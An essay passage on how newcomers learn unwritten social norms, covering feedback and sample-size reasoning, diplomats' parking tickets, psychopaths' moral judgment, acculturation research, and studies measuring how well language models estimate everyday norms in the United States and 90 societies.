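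The calculation assumes that the informants answer independently. If nine colleagues refuse coffee because the most senior of them refused first, the engineer has seen closer to one example than nine. The model also assumes that each question has a single correct answer, but locals often disagree. In Bunce's study, 75% of the Matsigenka would have given both cooking pots to the daughter who had none. A visitor who asked nine of them would identify the majority view 95% of the time. She would have to ask about 72 to estimate the proportion itself to within ten percentage points with the same confidence.

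### Why conditions and rarity add up

The example so far covers one question in one kind of situation. Whether the engineer should refuse a drink might depend on whether the person offering it is her superior, whether it is the first offer, whether he is already pouring one for himself, whether they are at work, whether other people are watching, and whether she is a guest. Six yes/no features make 2⁶ = 64 kinds of situation. If she learned each kind separately and needed nine examples of each, she would need at least 576 examples. If every offer were equally likely to be of any kind, she would need about 304 offers on average just to meet all 64 kinds once, because most of the later offers would be of kinds she had already met.

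With four more features, there would be 1,024 kinds. The 50 American situations differed in at least that many features, which helps explain why the Singaporean students learned so little from them.

Some situations are also rare. If one comes up on one day in 200, as a wedding or a funeral might, a newcomer will wait an average of 200 days to meet it once. About 16% of newcomers will still not have met it after a year, and meeting it nine times will take an average of 1,800 days, or almost five years. A newcomer who happens to go to three funerals in her first month could know the norm years before others who arrived when she did, without being any better at learning.

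Newcomers can therefore report little trouble with daily life after a few months, as Ward's students did, and still have hundreds of less common rules to learn, such as what to say to a colleague whose father has died.

### How assumptions reduce the number

Nobody learns 64 separate rules about accepting drinks. If the engineer assumes that only one of the six features determines the answer, she has 12 rules to choose from. After seven random examples with honest feedback, there is a better than 90% chance that only one of the 12 still fits. This assumption is her inductive bias, and it cuts the number of examples she needs from hundreds to seven. It would mislead her if the norm depended on a combination of two features, since none of her 12 rules would be right. She would then have to notice that they all kept failing and consider more complicated ones.

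People also have to decide how far a rule extends. Heyes describes work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues, who used behavioural experiments and Bayesian models to study, among other questions, why people tend to think that rules forbid particular acts rather than outcomes. In these models, a learner compares rules by how probable each one makes the examples she has seen.

For example, a newcomer might watch a park keeper tell off four people who have all just dropped litter. The rule might be that people must not drop litter, or that they must not leave it on the ground, which would also apply to anyone who walks past it. Both rules forbid what the four people did. But if half of the people he told off under the broader rule would be passers-by, the chance that all four would be droppers is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Under the narrower rule, all four would certainly be droppers. So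 if she thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, she should now think the narrower one 16 times as likely as the broader one.

This works only if the people she saw were a fair sample of those who get into trouble. If she was standing where she could see only people dropping litter, she can't learn anything from not seeing other passers-by scolded. The engineer has the same problem if she hears only her boss's offers.

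Nichols and colleagues also argue that general-purpose learning can explain why people assume they may do anything nobody has explicitly forbidden. If only four of the 64 kinds of situation call for a refusal, someone who starts from this assumption has only four exceptions to learn. But the assumption also leads the engineer to take the coffee, because nobody has ever told her not to.

Assumptions from home have the same drawback, which is probably why the non-Iranians in the taarof study did so much worse when the situation called for taarof. Say the engineer is 95% sure that accepting an offer at once is polite, and people's reactions point to the right answer 80% of the time. She would need about five examples on average before she thought she was probably wrong. If she had arrived with no opinion, one reaction would have been enough to make her lean the right way.

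### When locals hide their disapproval

In all the experiments, participants got feedback whether or not they had done something rude, but real locals often smile at a foreigner's mistakes. Suppose the engineer's colleagues always smile when she behaves correctly and smile nine times out of ten when she doesn't. A smile is then only slightly more likely when she is right than when she is wrong (10 to 9). If she started out unsure, she would need 28 smiles in a row to be 95% confident that she was behaving properly. If her colleagues hid their disapproval only two times in ten, she would need only two smiles.

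The false feedback in the greeting task went in both directions, so a patient learner could average out the errors. Polite people err only toward approval, so a learner who followed the majority of their reactions would conclude that everything she did was fine. She has to know that they are being polite and treat one frown as stronger evidence than nine smiles.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that people can learn quickly and easily from others' approval and disapproval. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame his technique, the seed or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can show dissatisfaction while the farmer is still planting. The argument depends on the neighbour wanting the farmer to do well and being willing to show what he thinks. A father teaching his son to farm has good reason to be blunt, but a colleague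 who will work with an engineer for six months may say nothing to avoid an awkward moment.

Strangers are even less likely to correct her. Heyes reviews evidence that people in Western countries rarely make a sacrifice to punish someone who has broken a norm but not harmed them, unless they think others are watching. People in small-scale societies rarely do so either, unless the offender has seriously hurt them or their relatives. Laboratory games had suggested that such punishment was common, perhaps because the players wanted to impress the experimenter. Frowning at someone is a smaller sacrifice than the punishments in those games, but people may be reluctant to do that too.

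When locals do react, the newcomer still has to work out what they are reacting to. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, more than 1,000 people could learn a norm about how to drink tea from pictures in which somebody reacted with anger, sadness or a neutral expression. The researchers then asked them an open question about how they or another person would act, without hinting that there was a norm. Only 48% of Germans gave an answer that showed they had learned it, compared with 30% of Israelis, 29% of Americans and 15% of Greeks. Some participants may have noticed the norm but not thought to mention it. At a real dinner, though, the host could also be reacting to the guest's choice of seat, clothes or topic of conversation.

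The effects of politeness and rarity multiply. If the engineer's boss offers her coffee every working day and shows his disapproval one time in ten, she will wait about two weeks on average for the first sign that she shouldn't accept it. If she can make a mistake only on one day in 200, and people are just as polite about it, she will wait about 2,000 days, or five and a half years. So when someone is slow to learn a rule that comes up every day, the feedback is probably polite or ambiguous, since there have been plenty of examples. Rules about weddings and funerals would be slow to learn even if everybody were frank, because examples are rare.

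If people never show their disapproval, more examples won't help. The American student in Thailand asked his classmates and learned that they minded when teachers were late. But asking works only for norms that locals can put into words. Most locals probably can't say how much eye contact to make when talking to a superior, to use Heyes's example. A newcomer has to learn that mostly from other people's reactions, even when those reactions are polite.

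## Is motivation or information the main obstacle for people?

Suppose that after a year the engineer in Iran still accepts her boss's first offer of coffee, which is rude. She faces an information constraint if she is willing to learn the norm but useful examples and honest reactions are scarce or hard to interpret. She faces a motivation constraint if she has seen enough disapproval to learn from but doesn't care to learn the norm or follow it. Her behaviour would look the same to her colleagues in both cases.

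Researchers can separate the effects of motivation and information by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They could show two groups of newcomers the same examples but pay only one group for each norm it learned, so any difference in knowledge would come from motivation. They could also pay both groups equally but show one of them more examples. Researchers can rarely do either when studying migrants, because migrants who want to fit in tend to meet more locals and so get more information.

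Some of the training experiments come close to separating motivation from information. Aoki randomly assigned some American students to read a culture assimilator about Japan, so the readers were presumably no keener to learn than the others. They still scored far higher, so the other students had lacked information. The Singaporean students who were given the 50 American situations could win a cash prize but still did not improve. This suggests that wanting to learn helps little when there are too few examples, though the evidence is weaker because there was no comparison group without a prize.

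Wanting to know a norm is also different from wanting to follow it. A con artist may study local manners carefully with no intention of being honest. Evidence about one motive is therefore not automatically evidence about the other.

### Diplomats who ignored their parking tickets

Until late 2002, New York City could ticket United Nations diplomats for parking illegally, but diplomatic immunity meant it couldn't make them pay. Over about five years, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, totaling over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries.

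In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets. The city made an example of 30 countries, and unpaid tickets fell by more than 98%. The table shows a few of the countries, each with a score for corruption at home based mostly on surveys of experts and investors. Higher scores mean more corruption, and the world average is zero.

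| Country | Corruption score | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

This is close to the ideal test, because the diplomats' motive changed and their information hardly did. The parking rules were the same in November 2002 as in September. The average Kuwaiti diplomat had been getting nearly five tickets a week, each one a notice that he had parked illegally. If diplomats had broken the rules because they didn't know them, a threat to take away their licence plates would not have changed their parking within weeks.

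Most of the illegal parking seems to have stopped after the change. When Fisman and Miguel counted paid and unpaid tickets together, their estimate implied a fall of about 97%. Counting both matters because the records of unpaid tickets include only those that stayed unpaid for at least 100 days, so diplomats could have kept parking illegally and started paying. Turkey's 25 diplomats already parked illegally and paid their fines before the change, so they had no unpaid tickets. A small part of the 97% fall may have happened only because a car that has lost its diplomatic plates no longer collects diplomatic tickets.

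Some diplomats may also have learned from the crackdown that New Yorkers really did mind. But this can't explain why diplomats from different countries had behaved so differently beforehand, when they all saw the same street signs and none of them had to pay. According to the statistical model, a country as uncorrupt as Norway would have about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than one as corrupt as Nigeria. The diplomats apparently already differed, when they arrived, in how willing they were to obey a rule that nobody enforced.

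The link between tickets and corruption at home is looser than that estimate suggests. The simple correlation between the corruption score and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, and Kuwait and Colombia both go against the pattern. But the link held after the researchers adjusted for national income, government salaries and the number of cars each mission had. It also held for tickets issued between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. more than five blocks from the UN, when diplomats were probably not on official business. Diplomats from more corrupt countries were also more likely to block a fire hydrant or double-park on a narrow street, which anyone can see causes trouble.

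Norwegian diplomats may have obeyed parking rules because they thought it right, or because they feared embarrassment at home. In Kelman's terms, obeying out of fear would be compliance. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, nearly all of them about the general problem. They also found no sign that countries called diplomats home early for getting tickets, and a former city official told them that missions rarely if ever punished anyone. They accept that this evidence isn't conclusive. If diplomats avoided tickets because they expected trouble, there would be no stories or recalls to find.

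Goodwill may have played a part too. Countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar countries that didn't. Tickets also dropped after the September 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, when immunity was still in force. Diplomats may have felt more sympathy for the city, but they may also have driven less.

Diplomats got about 6% more tickets each time their length of stay in New York doubled. Fisman and Miguel describe this as a rise of 8.4% for each extra month, but they entered time on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate isn't a monthly rate. The percentage rise was larger for diplomats from less corrupt countries, though they started with very few tickets, and the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each diplomat only with himself. Fisman and Miguel suggest that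 diplomats were learning over time how much they could get away with. If so, information did change their behaviour, but it made them follow the rule less, because they learned that nobody would punish them.

The parking study is good evidence that people can know a rule and still break it when they have no reason to follow it. It doesn't show how hard unwritten norms are to learn, because New York posts its parking rules on signs and notifies drivers with a ticket each time they break one, while the engineer in Iran gets no such notice when she takes the coffee.

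### Knowing right from wrong without caring

Psychopathy offers a test of whether people must care about norms to learn them, because people high in psychopathy may never care about them. They lack empathy and remorse, manipulate others and disregard social rules, but they usually grow up with parents and teachers who teach and enforce the same norms as everyone else's. If caring is necessary, they should be bad at saying what their society considers wrong.

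In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 yes-or-no moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a forensic clinic in the Netherlands, 23 other offenders there and 35 men with no convictions. Some dilemmas involved direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Others involved less direct harm, such as flipping a switch to divert the trolley. All three groups said yes more often when the harm was less direct, and they did not differ detectably in how often they said yes (*p* = 0.81).

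The title claims more than the experiment can support. With 14 men in one group and 35 in the other, the researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The psychopathic offenders did say yes more often in 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which directly harming one person would help others, and in four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Such dilemmas are also an odd test of whether someone knows his society's norms, because many of them have no agreed answer. In a larger Dutch sample, people approved of 37% of the direct harms and 75% of the indirect ones.

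In a different test, people have to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. In early research by James Blair, psychopathic offenders failed to make this distinction. They tended to say that every violation was wrong even if someone in authority allowed it, so by their answers wearing pyjamas to a restaurant was as bad as hitting the waiter.

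But a prisoner might answer that way to impress the psychologist, in which case the safest course is to condemn everything. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore used a forced-choice version of the task, which leaves less room for this strategy. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told the two kinds of wrong apart. This is better evidence than the dilemmas provide, because the sample was larger and most people agree on the answers.

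Later reviews mostly support the view that any deficit in psychopaths' moral judgment is small. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that studies that asked directly about right and wrong had not found consistent deficits. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Because there is some relationship, it is only roughly true that psychopaths know right from wrong.

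How researchers word the question can also matter. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read ten dilemmas and said whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Cima and colleagues had asked "Would you...?" and found no difference, although this result would lead one to expect one. Either the effect doesn't carry over from students to offenders, or Cima and colleagues' study was too small to show it.

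Even asking people whether an action is acceptable doesn't quite separate knowing a norm from holding it, because they can answer with their own opinion or society's. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some Americans whether they personally found actions acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only personal standards, it would be unrelated to people's answers about society. The review concludes that people high in psychopathy have somewhat different personal standards and also a somewhat different idea of what others think.

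A manipulative person who can reliably say that murder is wrong knows the norm but lacks the value behind it, and he may feel nothing when he says it. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* raises the common objection that such a person may simply be producing the right words, and points out that the law in many places distinguishes knowing that an act is prohibited from appreciating its moral significance. This is a serious objection to excusing or blaming people on the basis of a questionnaire, but it is less of a problem when the question is only whether they know the norm.

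Psychopathy is also an imperfect test of how much motivation matters. People high in psychopathy often have poor impulse control, so some of their bad behaviour may be a failure to stop themselves, as with the three-year-olds who point at the fuller tray. They may also have a strong motive to learn what other people approve of, since it is hard to charm or deceive people without knowing this. Their near-normal knowledge therefore shows that people can learn norms without sharing the values, but not that they can learn them with no motive at all.

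A weak motive might still slow the learning down. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits have a wider range of unusual moral views than adults with such traits. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, which would fit people learning the norms late, or that adults may have become better at hiding their views.

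Cortisol measurements hint that people who barely react to disapproval may need more of it before they learn. Students in Singapore whose cortisol rose more under stress learned a greeting rule faster, while the psychopathic offenders whom Cima and colleagues tested showed no significant rise under stress. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and 14 offenders is a small sample.

### Does wanting to learn make people learn faster?

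Experiments with simulated cultures hold information almost perfectly constant, since everyone gets the same examples. In five such studies, with 50 to 80 trials, Madan and colleagues found that people learn foreign norms faster if they believe they can get better at it. The researchers interpret this belief, a "growth mindset", as a source of motivation, because people try harder when they think they can succeed.

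That is plausible, but believing that you can learn something is different from wanting to. A migrant might be sure she could master the local etiquette but have no interest in doing so. The belief may also result from ability. People who picked up foreign customs easily on earlier trips have good reason to think they can do it again, and they would learn faster in the laboratory whatever they believed. The conference abstract that reports the five studies gives no effect sizes, so we also don't know whether learners with a growth mindset need five fewer trials or forty fewer.

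To rule out the influence of ability, researchers have to change the belief experimentally. Lam, Chao and Lau (2021), in *The Effect of a Growth Mindset Intervention on Cultural Competence*, induced a growth mindset in people, who then felt less anxious about meeting foreigners and more competent at it, and reported that living abroad went better for them. These are all self-reports, so measuring accuracy over 80 trials after such an intervention would be a much better test of whether the motive speeds up learning.

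If it does, the benefit would depend on the task. Extra effort could help with the simple greeting rule, but a learner who tried twice as hard at the American situations would still have only 50 examples.

### The wish for certainty and the company people keep

Motives don't always push newcomers towards the new society. Psychologists use "need for closure" to mean a dislike of uncertainty and a wish for definite answers. A newcomer with a strong need for closure wants to settle quickly on a way of doing things and stick to it. Kosic, Kruglanski and colleagues (2004), in *The social cognition of immigrants' acculturation*, studied this tendency in one group of Croatian immigrants and two groups of Polish immigrants in Italy.

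The effect of the need for closure depended on whom the immigrants had been close to when they arrived. Among those who had mostly kept company with people from their own country, immigrants with a stronger need for closure adopted less Italian culture and were more attached to their old one. The reverse was true among those who had been close to Italians from the start. The pattern appeared in all three samples and on several measures of acculturation.

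Two immigrants with the same motive can adopt very different norms because they got different information in their first weeks. For example, two women from Kraków might move to Rome, both hating not knowing what to do at a dinner party. One moves in with cousins, who tell her how Poles in Rome do it, and she quickly settles on their way. The other shares a flat with two Romans and settles just as quickly on the Roman way. A third woman, who doesn't mind uncertainty, might live with the cousins for a year and still be open to learning from Italians.

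Kosic and colleagues did not assign anyone's company or personality, so the immigrants who sought out Italians on arrival may have differed in other ways, such as already liking Italy more. In *Being prepared for acculturation*, Ramelli asked immigrants to recall their first friendships, and people who feel at home in a country may remember more local friends than they had. All these studies also measured which culture people leaned towards, not what they knew about it.

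Language skills seem to reduce the influence of a newcomer's first companions. Kosic, Ramelli Prati and Florack (2008), in *The Social Cognition of Acculturation*, found the same pattern for need for closure, and also found that first companions influenced later contact with locals only among immigrants who communicated poorly when they arrived. First companions may therefore matter partly because they determine whom a newcomer is able to learn from, whatever she would prefer.

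### Do attitudes to the new culture improve adaptation?

If motivation were the main obstacle, migrants who are keener on the new culture should adapt better. Researchers have long sorted migrants by whether they take up the new culture and whether they keep the old one. The strategy of doing both is called "integration", only keeping the old culture is "separation", only taking up the new one is "assimilation", and doing neither is "marginalization". A widely cited 2013 meta-analysis reported a correlation of 0.50 between integration and adaptation, which would make attitudes very important.

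Bierwiaczonek and Kunst (2021), in *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis*, showed that the figure was a "counternull", the value that fits the data exactly as well as zero does, and not an average of the studies' results, as most readers would assume. If a study finds a correlation of 0.10 that could be due to chance, the counternull is about 0.20. When Bierwiaczonek and Kunst averaged the results of the same 83 studies in the usual way, the correlation with adaptation was 0.09 for integration, 0.12 for orientation towards the new culture and 0.11 for orientation towards the old one. Each accounts for about 1% of the differences in adaptation between people.

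Migrants may grow fond of a country because they find life there easy, so Bierwiaczonek and Kunst pooled another 19 studies that followed a total of 6,791 people over time. They tested whether people's attitudes predicted their later adaptation, after accounting for how well adapted they already were. Most of the effects were close to zero. The largest was −0.13, for separation, which predicted slightly more difficulty managing in the new society. The next largest was 0.09, for orientation towards the new culture. Even these may be overestimates, because the method tends to inflate such effects.

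This test is much stricter than the simple correlations, and its result counts against the idea that a newcomer's attitude largely decides how well she adapts. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst conclude that policymakers should pay more attention to discrimination, language barriers and social support. *Down the rabbit hole* (2024) calls the findings a major challenge to acculturation theory. Defenders of the older view reply that the new averages are too low and that the studies that followed people over time don't justify such a strong conclusion.

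The study is seriously limited as a test of motivation against information, because its participants may vary too little in motivation. Nearly 70% of the people whom the researchers could classify counted as integrated, and fewer than 4% as marginalized. If most of the sample was already fairly willing to take up the new culture, motivation could seem to make little difference even if it matters a lot, and the results reveal little about people who are less willing.

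Some of the 19 studies also counted contact with locals as a sign of acculturation, although contact is a source of information as much as a sign of wanting to fit in. Some measured adaptation by school grades or the intention to drop out. None of these measures shows how accurately people could predict what locals would approve of. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst add that attitudes may matter more shortly after migrants arrive, before they have learned the language and made friends.

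### How motivation brings information

In one of the studies they pooled, Doucerain and colleagues followed 98 international students in Canada and found that those who were more drawn to Canadian culture at the start took part in more social life with Canadians early on. The young immigrants to Germany who had wanted to move, and had felt ready for it, also tended to use German earlier than their peers. Willing newcomers might therefore spend those early months in situations where they see more examples to learn from.

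A rough calculation shows how much motivation could matter. Suppose a keen newcomer has 20 conversations a week with locals and notices 80% of their honest reactions, while an indifferent one has 5 conversations and notices 40%. If locals react honestly in one conversation out of ten, the keen newcomer notices 1.6 honest reactions a week and the indifferent one 0.2. Of that eightfold difference, a factor of two comes from paying more attention and a factor of four from having more conversations.

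In a laboratory, both would complete the same 80 trials, and the eightfold difference would shrink to twofold. Experiments that hold information fixed are therefore the right way to test whether motivation has an effect of its own, but they leave out what may be its largest effect in real life, which is to increase contact. In surveys, researchers who compare keen and indifferent migrants without controlling for contact can't tell how the keen ones learned, while controlling for it removes most of the difference that keenness made.

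Motivation doesn't help a newcomer, though, if nobody invites her. In the large meta-analysis by Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, perceived discrimination had one of the strongest links to poor adaptation, which may be partly because people exclude newcomers who want to learn. A few snubs can also make a newcomer less willing to learn, so that a lack of information becomes a lack of motivation. Researchers who surveyed her two years later would see that she knew few local norms and didn't want to learn more, and they could easily conclude that she had never tried.

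### Knowing, following and holding

Lack of information looks like a bigger obstacle to knowing a norm than lack of motivation. Students learned a good deal about Japan from an hour of good examples, and people high in psychopathy know most of what their society disapproves of without sharing its concerns. Some motive is surely necessary, if only to pay attention, and a strong one probably speeds up learning by bringing people into contact with locals. But most newcomers already have some reason to learn the rules, since mistakes are embarrassing and can lose them a job, and they tend not to get enough honest feedback. This conclusion is fairly secure for unwritten norms, though it rests on combining several imperfect studies.

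Once people know a norm, whether they follow it depends mainly on motivation. The diplomats' illegal parking is the clearest case, and the effect was very large, but it may be unusual because parking illegally in Manhattan saves a good deal of time and money. Refusing a first cup of coffee takes almost no effort, so an ordinary newcomer who learns that rule will probably follow it. Ignorance may therefore cause most of the mistakes in everyday manners that locals see. Motivation matters more when a norm demands a large sacrifice, as when a family expects a grown son to send half his wages home. Skill and self-control matter too, since people can know a rule and want to follow it but still get it wrong.

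More information is clearly not enough to make someone hold a value. A young refugee in Norway may know what people there expect of a twenty-year-old and still dislike it. Saying that motivation is the obstacle is close to true by definition, because to hold a value is to care about it. It is more useful to ask what makes people start to care, and incentives alone may not do it. Fisman and Miguel wondered whether diplomats who had got used to parking legally would keep doing so out of habit or conviction, but they could not tell from their data. To find out, the city would have had to stop taking away licence plates and count the tickets again.

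## What do language models know about norms, and do they act on it?

Researchers can ask a language model how acceptable people in a country find some behaviour, then compare its answer with a survey of people there. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) did this for the United States. It combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, swearing and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. A sample of 555 Americans had rated them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), each rating 50.

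The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a model made by OpenAI, to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the real averages, was 0.68 points. The researchers scored each participant's own ratings the same way, and none of the 555 people came closer. A few months later they repeated the test with three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

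| Model | Mean error | Mean error, rounded | Participants it beat | Participants it beat, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are fairer, because the participants could answer only in whole numbers. If the average for a scenario is 4.5, no participant could get closer to it than half a point. After rounding, two participants did better than GPT-4.5. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model for each scenario, while each person answered only once. But neither advantage is large enough to explain why the models beat nearly everyone.

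### Predicting an average and giving an opinion

A more serious problem is that the models estimated what others would say, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half of Americans rate kissing at the movies 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so everybody is off by 2, even people who know exactly how opinion divides. A model that answers 5 has no error.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but argue that people rating how appropriate something is are mostly reporting a shared standard as they understand it, rather than their personal taste. That is surely true of someone who gives shouting in church a 0, but less true of someone rating swearing in a bar, where people know that others disagree with them. The study can't show how much of a participant's error came from not knowing the norm and how much from disagreeing with it.

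The same group later gave people the models' task. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people and six models estimated the averages for the same 555 scenarios, and the models were clearly more accurate than the average person. So the models' advantage doesn't depend on people having been given a different task, although beating the average person is a weaker result than beating everybody.

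People often gave extreme ratings even when the researchers had asked for an average. A woman who would never shout on a bus might rate it 0 when the average is 1.5. Her answer would be scored as an error, even though she would behave correctly on the bus. Some of the human error on this test therefore comes from difficulty estimating averages, which people rarely have to do.

Models may be good at it because their training text contains the views of a vast number of people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes them as aggregators of opinion for this reason. On this account, comparing a model with one participant is a bit like comparing a crowd with one of its members, and the crowd would usually do better even if its members were no better informed than that person.

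### Mistakes the models share

The table shows some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, and how far each model's estimate was above or below the American average.

| Scenario | Average rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
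| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated "reading in church" as reading a novel during the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. Kissing at the movies may be more common in fiction than in real cinemas, where it happens in front of other viewers. The researchers think such errors may show the limits of what a system can learn from patterns in text.

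That may be too pessimistic. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake about reading in church, and only GPT-4.5 badly misjudged waving to a friend. Some of these errors are also more about what a four-word phrase means than about what Americans approve of. A model that misjudged "reading in church" might have judged "reading aloud from the hymn book" correctly.

Across all 555 scenarios, though, the models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of this correlation comes from the survey, because any sampling error in the American averages affects every model's score alike. But the averages were fairly precise, with a typical standard error of 0.32 points, and sampling error of that size would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

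Shared errors make it less useful to ask several models. If *n* estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If the errors of four models have an average correlation of 0.49, averaging their answers would leave 79% of a single model's error, a reduction of only about a fifth. Averaging the answers of four people whose errors were unrelated would halve the error. This fits the follow-up, where combining models helped little, combining people helped a great deal, and combining both worked best. To find out how Americans feel about singing in a lift, for example, it would be better to ask a model and several Americans than to ask several models.

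### Ninety societies

Americans write a large share of the text on the internet, so the United States is probably an easy case for language models. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a harder test, based on the same group's earlier survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. Models had to estimate the average rating in each society on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, whereas earlier tests, such as NormAd, had mostly asked them whether a piece of etiquette was acceptable in a given country.

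| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, within a scenario | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Respondents it beat in an average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% | 58% |

The first column shows that the models can rank the scenarios roughly correctly within a society. But much of that ranking is common to most societies, since laughing suits a party better than a funeral in nearly any country. The second column shows how well the models identify which societies are more accepting of a given behaviour. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation between societies. A newcomer with only this knowledge would understand how people behave in general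 but know little about her new country.

The models also understated the differences between societies, making them less than half as large as the survey had measured. This is largely what someone unsure of the answer should do, though Eriksson and colleagues treat it as a separate failing. To minimize squared error, guesses that have a correlation of *r* with the true values should be spread *r* times as widely as those values. With *r* at about 0.3, the ideal spread would be around 30% of the true spread, so the models' 43–49% was, if anything, too wide. Spreading the guesses more widely would make the models look less biased but increase their errors.

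In a test on 16 societies, prompting Claude in the local language instead of English doubled the spread of its answers from 41% to 82%, but only raised their correlation with the survey from 0.24 to 0.29. None of the four models could reproduce the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

The last column compares each model with individual people, who again gave their own opinions, which favours the models. Even so, three of the models beat only about half of the respondents in an average society, and each did far worse in at least one society. GPT-5.4 beat just 2% of respondents in its worst society and 92% in its best. These scores also depend on how a model uses the scale. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did and exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour. Claude did this least, which probably explains its lead,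 because it was no better than the others at telling societies apart.

#### Which societies do models know least about?

The models ranked the scenarios within a society least accurately in Africa, where their average correlations were 0.76–0.79, compared with 0.86–0.91 in the West, which here includes all of Europe. Their errors were also larger in societies that score lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

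The data only weakly support the explanation that the models do worse on less developed societies because the training text contains less about them. These societies tended to have more unusual norms and to draw weaker distinctions between scenarios, and both went with larger errors. Adjusting for both removed most of the link between development and error. The models also captured similar shares of each society's departure from the world average, roughly 18–33% for African societies and 18–29% for Western ones. They were therefore about equally poor at predicting what is distinctive about Nigeria and about Norway, but the Norwegian ratings were closer to what they would have predicted without any information about the country.

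The kind of behaviour mattered more. On average, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking and 0.11 for reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues think that people may write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn tourists not to kiss in public in some countries, but few mention whether people talk on the bus. This conclusion is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours, but it fits the idea that norms too obvious to mention are hard to learn from text.

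When the researchers didn't name a country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its ratings for Australia. Someone in Lagos who asks for advice on manners without saying where she is may well get advice close to what a model would give for the United States.

The models also knew little about how norms had changed. The researchers asked them what people would have said twenty years earlier and compared the answers with an older survey. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Only Gemini did better, at 65%.

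About 70% of respondents in a typical society were students, so the survey may not represent whole countries. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, the correlation between its answers and the students' was still only 0.30. Newer models may do better. The researchers used some, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help write the paper but did not test them.

### Norms on video

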